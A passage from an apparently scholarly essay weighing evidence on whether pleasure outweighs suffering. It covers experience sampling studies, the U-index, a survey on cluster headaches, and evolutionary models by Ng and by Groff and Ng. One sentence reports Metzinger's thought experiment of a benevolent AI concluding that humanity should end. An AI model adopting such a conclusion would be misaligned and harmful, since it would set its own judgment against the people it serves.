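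The results vary greatly with the question asked. Diener and the psychologist Randy Larsen collected 3,509 reports from 42 students, about 84 each, and 94% of the reports included some happiness. That is an easy standard to meet, because a person can feel some happiness while mostly worried. The finding is therefore compatible with another sampling study, cited by Haybron, in which the average participant had negative emotions, including stress and fatigue, more than a third of the time.

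The philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2016), in *Suffering*, used a much stricter test. He asked advanced philosophy students in Mainz to imagine an afterlife made up only of moments from this life, replayed forever in random order. For seven days, their phones received ten text messages a day at random times. Each time, they decided whether they would take the moment just before the phone vibrated into the afterlife. They chose an average of 11.8 moments each, or almost 31%, with individual totals ranging from 0 to 36. In a second pilot study, Metzinger left out the afterlife and asked whether they would like to relive the moment in this life. The figure fell to just over 28%.

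Metzinger warns that these data "cannot count as significant" and that philosophy students aren't a representative sample. Many answers also seem to be missing. If 11.8 moments were 31% of the total, the average student answered about 38 of the 70 signals, or 54%.

The psychologists Matt Killingsworth, Lisa Stewart and Joshua Greene asked 8,500 people at random times what they were doing, and whether they would skip to the end of it if doing so had no negative consequences. Someone who skipped making tea, for example, would next experience drinking it, with the tea made as usual. Participants, who tended to be wealthier and better educated than average, would have skipped 40% of their lives. MacAskill describes these results in *What We Owe the Future*, and Fast Company Middle East's *The surprising benefit of learning to resist the urge to skip* reproduces the passage. In 2022, MacAskill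 described the work as unpublished, and the three psychologists do not appear to have published it since.

| What people considered | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whether they felt any happiness | Diener and Larsen | 94% of reports: yes |
| Whether to keep the moment for an eternal afterlife | Metzinger | 31% of moments: yes |
| Whether to relive the moment in this life | Metzinger | 28% of moments: yes |
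| Whether to jump to the end of the activity | Killingsworth, Stewart and Greene | 40% of waking time: yes |

These figures don't conflict. A mildly pleasant moment, such as reading an article on a train, may not be worth repeating, especially if much of the pleasure was in learning something new. The afterlife sets an even higher standard, because if the chosen moments repeat forever, adding a mildly good one to a list of wonderful ones makes eternity worse on average. A student who cared only about pleasure should choose just the best moment, as long as it didn't get boring. One of Metzinger's students objected that most moments are neutral. Metzinger interprets such replies as attempts to explain away an unwelcome result, but the student could be right.

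People may also want to skip an experience that is better than nothing, because skipping it brings the next one sooner. Someone on the way to a party may want to skip a pleasant train journey because the party will be better. A blog post called *40% of the average life isn't worth living* counts any experience people would skip as worse than nothing, and calculates that the average American adult would skip 23 years. People may also refuse to skip an experience that feels bad, as when a woman sitting with her dying father is miserable but doesn't want to miss a minute.

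The same percentages could come from a day that is above or below neutral overall. Suppose a person's ten sampled moments score 4, 4, 3, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, −1 and −2. She would relive the best three. She would skip the worst two, and also two of the mildly good ones because she is impatient for what comes next. Nine of the ten include at least a little happiness. Her answers are close to those in all three studies, and her total is +13. If the two bad moments scored −10 and −12 instead, all her answers could stay the same, but her total would be −6.

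MacAskill also reports, going beyond a count of hours, that participants' bad experiences cancelled out nearly 60% of their good ones, and that for more than a tenth of people the bad outweighed the good. If the bad experiences were the 40% of the time that people would skip, and all hours were equally intense, the bad would have cancelled out 67% of the good. The reported figure of nearly 60% would then mean that an average bad hour was about nine tenths as bad as an average good hour was good. On these numbers, most participants' lives were above neutral, but not by a wide margin.

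### Counting unpleasant time

The economist Alan Krueger, Kahneman and their colleagues proposed the U-index, which doesn't require people to weigh their experiences. It is the share of time in which a person's strongest feeling is negative. For example, an hour in which someone rates stress at 4 and happiness at 3 counts as unpleasant. Because the measure depends only on which feeling is strongest, it still works if one person rates a feeling at 4 and another rates an equally strong feeling at 5.

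Researchers usually calculate the share of time people spend in an unpleasant state by asking them to divide the previous day into episodes and rate their feelings in each. This relies on memory, but only of one day. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman puts the share at 19% for women in one Midwestern American city, 16% for French women and 14% for Danish women. These samples don't represent whole nations, but they suggest that unpleasant time is a minority of waking life in rich countries. Unpleasant time was unevenly spread, and about half of the participants went a whole day without an unpleasant episode.

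The U-index counts an hour of mild irritation the same as an hour of agony, so it can't give a net total. For the American figure of 19%, the total would be negative only if the average unpleasant hour were more than about 4.3 times as bad as the average remaining hour is good, and the index doesn't measure whether it is.

The economist George Loewenstein (2009), in *That Which Makes Life Worthwhile*, raises a different objection, that the U-index leaves out meaning. His father spent part of the Second World War in a prison camp, so hungry that he dug up worms to eat, and once described it as the peak experience of his life. On the U-index, much of that time would count as unpleasant. Loewenstein admits that his father may have forgotten some of the misery, but he thinks the camp gave his father's life more meaning than the comfortable years in the suburbs did. A hedonist would say that the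 time in the camp was still bad, whatever it meant to him later, but anyone who thinks meaning counts towards wellbeing would need to measure more than feelings.

### What sampling misses

Random signals can easily miss rare, extreme suffering. If someone is in agony for one waking hour in a thousand, a week of 70 signals has about a 93% chance of missing it. In a larger study with 3,509 reports from people like this, three or four should fall in hours of agony, provided that people in agony answer.

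People often don't respond when a study signals them to report on their current experience. They may be ill or having an argument, but they may also be playing football or having sex. In Metzinger's first study, the true share of moments worth keeping could have been anywhere from 17%, if the students would have kept none of the moments they didn't report, to 62%, if they would have kept all of them. Some people never enter such studies. MacAskill notes that the results on which experiences people would skip don't represent prisoners or the homeless. People who are dying or severely depressed are also unlikely to sign up.

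The Organisation for the Prevention of Intense Suffering (OPIS) ran an online pilot survey in 2024 and 2025 to look for suffering of this kind. It asked 485 people to rate how they felt at that moment, and to estimate how long they had suffered from their worst conditions over a year. On its scale, 10 meant the worst suffering imaginable. OPIS recruited partly through patient support groups, and respondents' average life satisfaction was 4.8, compared with 6.7 in OECD countries. The survey therefore can't show how common extreme suffering is in the general population.

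The answers on cluster headaches, which cause excruciating pain around one eye, show how hard such suffering is to measure. Forty-five people with the condition estimated that they spent an average of 112 days a year at 9 or 10. OPIS thinks this is much too high, and its own rough calculation gives about 17 days, assuming three hours of severe attacks a day during active periods. People seem to have remembered more suffering than they experienced, the opposite of what the Pollyanna principle predicts. But the ratings people gave for the present moment probably understate suffering, because hardly anyone fills in a survey during an attack.

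People who currently had cluster headaches rated their life satisfaction at 5.5 on average, slightly above the survey's overall average. OPIS suggests that this is because the attacks pass and the patients support one another. People can thus report middling life satisfaction while regularly experiencing some of the worst pain known.

Rating scales may also compress intense states. Someone who rates a bad cold at 3 can rate a cluster headache at no more than 10, even if it is fifty times worse. Suppose a person spends 90% of their time at +3 and 10% at −9, for an average of +1.8. If the state rated −9 is really ten times as bad as +3 is good, the average falls to −0.3. Compression could also hide intense joy, so correcting for it would lower some people's averages and raise others'.

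## Would evolution make suffering outweigh pleasure?

If people's reports can't settle whether pleasure outweighs suffering, the reasons feelings evolved might help. On the usual view, feelings guide behaviour by tracking gains and losses in fitness, an organism's success in passing on its genes. Eating when hungry is pleasant because animals that enjoyed it left more descendants. In *The smoke detector principle*, the psychiatrist Nesse (2018) classes pain and anxiety, along with coughing and vomiting, as protective responses that help to prevent something worse.

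This view doesn't by itself favour either pleasure or suffering. If a successful hunt feels like +5 and a failed one like −5, the hunter has a 10-point incentive to succeed. Adding 4 to both makes them +9 and −1, and subtracting 4 makes them +1 and −9, but the gap is 10 points in every case. If half of all hunts succeed, the average feeling is 0 in the first case, +4 in the second and −4 in the third. The hunter would try equally hard in all three, provided that the feelings from resting and everything else the hunter might do shifted by the same amount.

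In *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, the economists Rayo and Becker (2007) explain why happiness might track relative success. In their model, happiness has an upper and a lower limit, and people can't tell two options apart if the difference in expected happiness is too small. For example, a forager's happiness might run from 0 to 10, and she might notice only differences of a point or more. If that range has to cover every harvest from 0 to 1,000 pieces of fruit, a tree with 40 pieces and a tree with 60 seem the same to her. If it covers only harvests from 0 to 100, the trees are two points apart, so she can tell which is better.

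Happiness is therefore most useful when its whole range is concentrated around the harvest she can expect, and shifts as her prospects change. She gets used to good and bad seasons, and compares herself with neighbours who face the same weather. Her happiness then depends on luck, and its average is the same in every period. *The pursuit of happiness* adds that this kind of happiness may help people learn.

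But the average could be above or below neutral, because Rayo and Becker's 2005 draft sets the limits of happiness at 0 and 1 only for convenience. If the forager beats her expectations half the time, limits of −1 and +9 give an average of +4, and limits of −9 and +1 give −4. An appendix considers a "neutral" level of happiness that is best for the body, with a penalty for departing from it in either direction, but that level could still feel mildly good or mildly bad.

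### False alarms

Pessimists can add that overlooking a threat is often worse than overlooking an opportunity, since someone who misses a meal can eat later but someone who ignores a lion may be killed. In Nesse's example, fleeing from a noise uses 100 calories and prevents a lion attack that would do harm equivalent to 10,000 calories. Fleeing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion is above 100/10,000, or 1%. At that threshold, 99% of flights are false alarms even though the response is working as it should, just as a working smoke detector goes off when someone burns toast.

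*An evolutionary medicine perspective on pain and its disorders* applies the principle to pain. Pain often seems stronger or longer-lasting than necessary, since people can usually take painkillers safely. Too little alarm is also dangerous. *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience* cites evidence that people who are not prone to anxiety have worse long-term survival than people who are moderately prone to it, partly because they have more fatal accidents as young adults.

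This explains why people feel more fear than the danger warrants, but it doesn't show that they feel more bad than good, as the pessimist's argument requires. Someone who panics for a minute at each of twenty harmless noises spends about 2% of a 16-hour day in fear. The formula doesn't show how bad those minutes feel, because it measures the burden of a response in calories, and a response that uses few calories can feel dreadful.

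Anxiety that lasts all day would matter more. *Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments*, an essay about wild animals, argues that states such as hunger and vigilance can't fade with repetition, because an animal that got used to hunger would stop looking for food. It adds that these states should more often be negative, since more things can go wrong for an animal than can go right all at once. But the number of ways things can go wrong doesn't determine how much time an animal spends in those states. Most possible temperatures would make a room too hot or too cold, but a good thermostat still keeps it comfortable for most of the day.

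The same essay makes a stronger point about chronic pain. Natural selection does little to prevent arthritis that develops after people have had their children, and some back pain results from a spine inherited from four-legged ancestors. An animal in constant pain can often still reproduce, whereas one in constant bliss would probably neglect food and danger. This would explain why, as Benatar claims, there is chronic pain but no chronic pleasure. It is a good reason to expect no permanent ecstasy, but it doesn't rule out lasting mild contentment, because a mildly contented person still notices hunger.

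### Ng's argument from the cost of feeling

Ng (1995), an economist, tried to derive the balance mathematically in *Towards Welfare Biology*. He asked why starving animals suffer, when they could have evolved merely to enjoy themselves less. His answer rests on five assumptions:

1. Enjoyment and suffering both use up energy and other resources.
2. Each extra unit of feeling costs more than the last.
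3. Suffering costs about as much to produce as enjoyment.
4. Each animal either reproduces and enjoys an amount *E*, or fails and suffers an amount *S*, with *n* failures for every success.
5. Natural selection makes the gap between success and failure, *E* + *S*, as large as possible for a given total cost.

These assumptions break the tie between the three hunters. Suppose the resources a feeling uses equal the square of its strength. Feelings of +5 and −5 use 25 + 25 = 50 units, while +9 and −1 use 81 + 1 = 82, as do +1 and −9. Splitting a 10-point gap evenly between pleasure and pain therefore uses the least.

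When failures outnumber successes, an even split between enjoyment and suffering no longer uses the fewest resources. Resources can increase the enjoyment of the one animal that succeeds, or they can be shared among the *n* animals that fail, increasing the suffering of each. At the best division, *nE*′ = *S*′, where *E*′ and *S*′ are the extra feeling that one more unit of resources would produce in a single animal. The suffering from each failure is then smaller than the enjoyment from each success. Ng thought that the number of failures would more than make up for this, so that total suffering, *nS*, would exceed total enjoyment, *E*. He called this the Buddhist Premise.

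Groff and Ng (2019) showed in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom* that the conclusion doesn't follow. In their counterexample, the strength of a feeling equals its cost raised to the power of ¾. This satisfies all five assumptions, but gives *E* = *n*³*S*, which is far more than *nS*. For a general power *a*, the same condition gives *E* = *n*^(*a*/(1 − *a*)) × *S*. The table shows the results for four failures per success, counting the suffering of each failure as 1.

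| Strength of feeling | Enjoyment of the one success | Suffering of the four failures |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the power ⅓ | 2 | 4 |
| Cost to the power ½ | 4 | 4 |
| Cost to the power ¾ | 64 | 4 |

Suffering is sure to predominate if the square of the strength of feeling, and not just the strength itself, rises more and more slowly as the body devotes more resources to it. If strength is proportional to a power of those resources, this means the power is below ½. Groff and Ng know of no evidence on whether real feelings meet this condition, and conclude that evolutionary theory alone should leave us agnostic.

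They also try a logarithmic function, because perception is often logarithmic. For example, the difference between lines of 10 and 11 centimetres is about as noticeable as the difference between lines of 100 and 110. Either suffering or enjoyment can still predominate, depending on how many resources the animal can devote to feeling. More resources shift the balance towards suffering, so animals with more intense experiences might fare worse. That could include humans, but a larger brain may also need more resources to produce the same feeling, which would weaken the effect.

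Many people had relied on the original result. Groff (2019) observes in *How much do wild animals suffer* that writers who claimed suffering predominates often cited several sources, all of which cited Ng. Groff also cautions against treating the correction as proof of the opposite view, and has said that arguments of this kind deserve "relatively low epistemic weight".

### From animals to humans

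Even if someone proved that suffering predominates in nature, we would learn little about typical human lives. Ng's pessimism is mainly about animals that die young. A bullfrog lays 6,000 to 20,000 eggs at a time, and nearly all the offspring starve or get eaten, whereas humans usually have one child at a time. Ng thought that an animal that avoids starvation and manages to mate probably has a good life, and that our "lucky species" appears to have positive welfare.

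The model gives different results when failure is less common. If half of all individuals succeed, *n* is 1 and total enjoyment equals total suffering. If most succeed, *n* is below 1, and the condition that guaranteed more suffering guarantees more enjoyment instead. With four successes for every failure and a power of ⅓, total enjoyment is twice total suffering. But with a power of ¾, the rare failures hurt so much that total suffering is 16 times total enjoyment.

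A human life also contains thousands of meals, conversations and quarrels rather than a single success or failure, and people without children can be happy. Applying the model to these smaller events would require knowing how often they go badly and how much of the body's resources the feelings use. Groff and Ng say the model would be less informative for any species if emotions evolved mainly to regulate mood or focus attention.

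### Reasons to expect good feelings

Diener, Kanazawa, Suh and Oishi suggest that the positive mood offset may be an adaptation, because a mildly good mood supports health, sociability and exploration. They admit that this needs more evidence. Good health and good company also improve people's moods, so a correlation doesn't show that the mood came first. The offset also conflicts with Ng's view that people feel neutral most of the time because feelings use up resources. The two views could both be partly right if a slightly good mood uses few resources and is useful enough to justify them.

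*An Adaptive Motivation Approach to Understanding the ‘How’ and ‘Why’ of Wellbeing* offers a different reason for optimism, a model in which people's instincts, routines and plans lead them towards situations that increase their evolutionary fitness, so they meet things worth approaching more often than things worth avoiding. That seems plausible for anyone with some control over their day. But even if pleasant events are more frequent, a few terrible ones could still outweigh them.

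Another optimistic argument starts from the fact that outcomes are good or bad relative to some default. If a walker meets a snake, escaping a bite benefits her as much as a bite would harm her. The escape feels minor only because she expected it. If feelings measure departures from expectations, bad surprises can be stronger than good ones only if they are rarer. Suppose a bite would reduce her fitness by 100 units and has a 1% chance of happening, so the expected loss is 1 unit. A bite then feels like −99 and an escape like +1, so the 99 escapes expected for every bite cancel it out.

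This suggests that good and bad feelings were roughly balanced in the conditions in which humans evolved. But people's feelings don't closely follow their expectations. A visit to the dentist can be awful even after months of preparation. So the emotional default may still suit those earlier conditions, while people have since changed their surroundings to their liking and now live longer, with less illness and less hard labour. On this argument, human feelings should now be positive on balance.

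The argument works only if the default changes slowly. If it moved as quickly as the reference point in Rayo and Becker's model, progress would leave average happiness unchanged. The evidence that people adapt only partly to unemployment and disability somewhat supports a slower default. But modern conditions can also make feelings worse. *Evolutionary psychiatry* notes that alarms suited to a more dangerous world cause much unnecessary suffering in a safer one. People also seek drugs that leave them addicted and miserable.

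The initial balance is harder to defend. Even if gains and losses cancel out in units of fitness, losing a unit could still cause more suffering than gaining one causes pleasure, and the snake example doesn't rule this out.

### Could evolution hide a bad life from us?

Metzinger suggests that natural selection may have made people unable to see how bad their lives are. His small studies suggested that people wouldn't choose to relive most of their moments. If so, noticing this might paralyse them and stop them having children, so selection would favour people who don't notice. He proposes that people tell themselves an unrealistically optimistic story about their lives, and think on a longer timescale whenever the present is boring or unpleasant. For example, a student on a dull afternoon in the library might think about the doctorate it will lead to. Metzinger calls this narrative self-deception,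 and describes it as a "speculative hypothesis".

He also thinks people have an existence bias that leads them to do almost anything to stay alive, even when this is irrational. He has imagined a benevolent AI that lacks this bias and concludes that humanity should end. If people have this bias, their wish to go on living is poor evidence that their lives are good. Asking people when life becomes worse than death would also tend to put the neutral level too low. But selection would favour a strong wish to live whether lives were good or bad, so the wish isn't evidence that they are bad either.

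The example of the three hunters helps show when concealment would be useful. Subtracting 4 points from every feeling doesn't change anyone's choice between hunting and resting. It could change a choice between living and dying, because death involves no feelings to subtract from. Animals that can't think about death would behave as before. Humans can think about it, but they wouldn't need illusions about life to keep going. A fear of death would be enough, and so would feelings that were better to begin with.

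Metzinger's hypothesis suggests some predictions, although no evidence could count against it if every cheerful answer counts as self-deception. For example, if the optimism comes from a long-term story, people should judge their lives as a whole more favourably than their recent feelings. In the worldwide survey described earlier, people instead gave more favourable answers about the previous day's feelings. This is only modest evidence against the hypothesis, because the two measures aren't equivalent and the story may affect how people remember yesterday.

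Researchers could test the idea more directly by showing people a summary of their own momentary ratings. If the idea is right, people who learn and believe that most of their moments were bad should lose some motivation. Researchers would have to decide beforehand what counts as explaining the results away.

Selection for cheerful beliefs could also produce cheerful feelings. A student may enjoy imagining her finished thesis, even if nobody will ever read it. Hedonists count pleasure even when it comes from a false belief, so if people spent much of the day thinking optimistically about their lives, their lives would be somewhat better as a result. Optimism wouldn't remove physical pain such as toothache. But if good moods make people healthier and more sociable, selection would have favoured the feelings as well as the beliefs.
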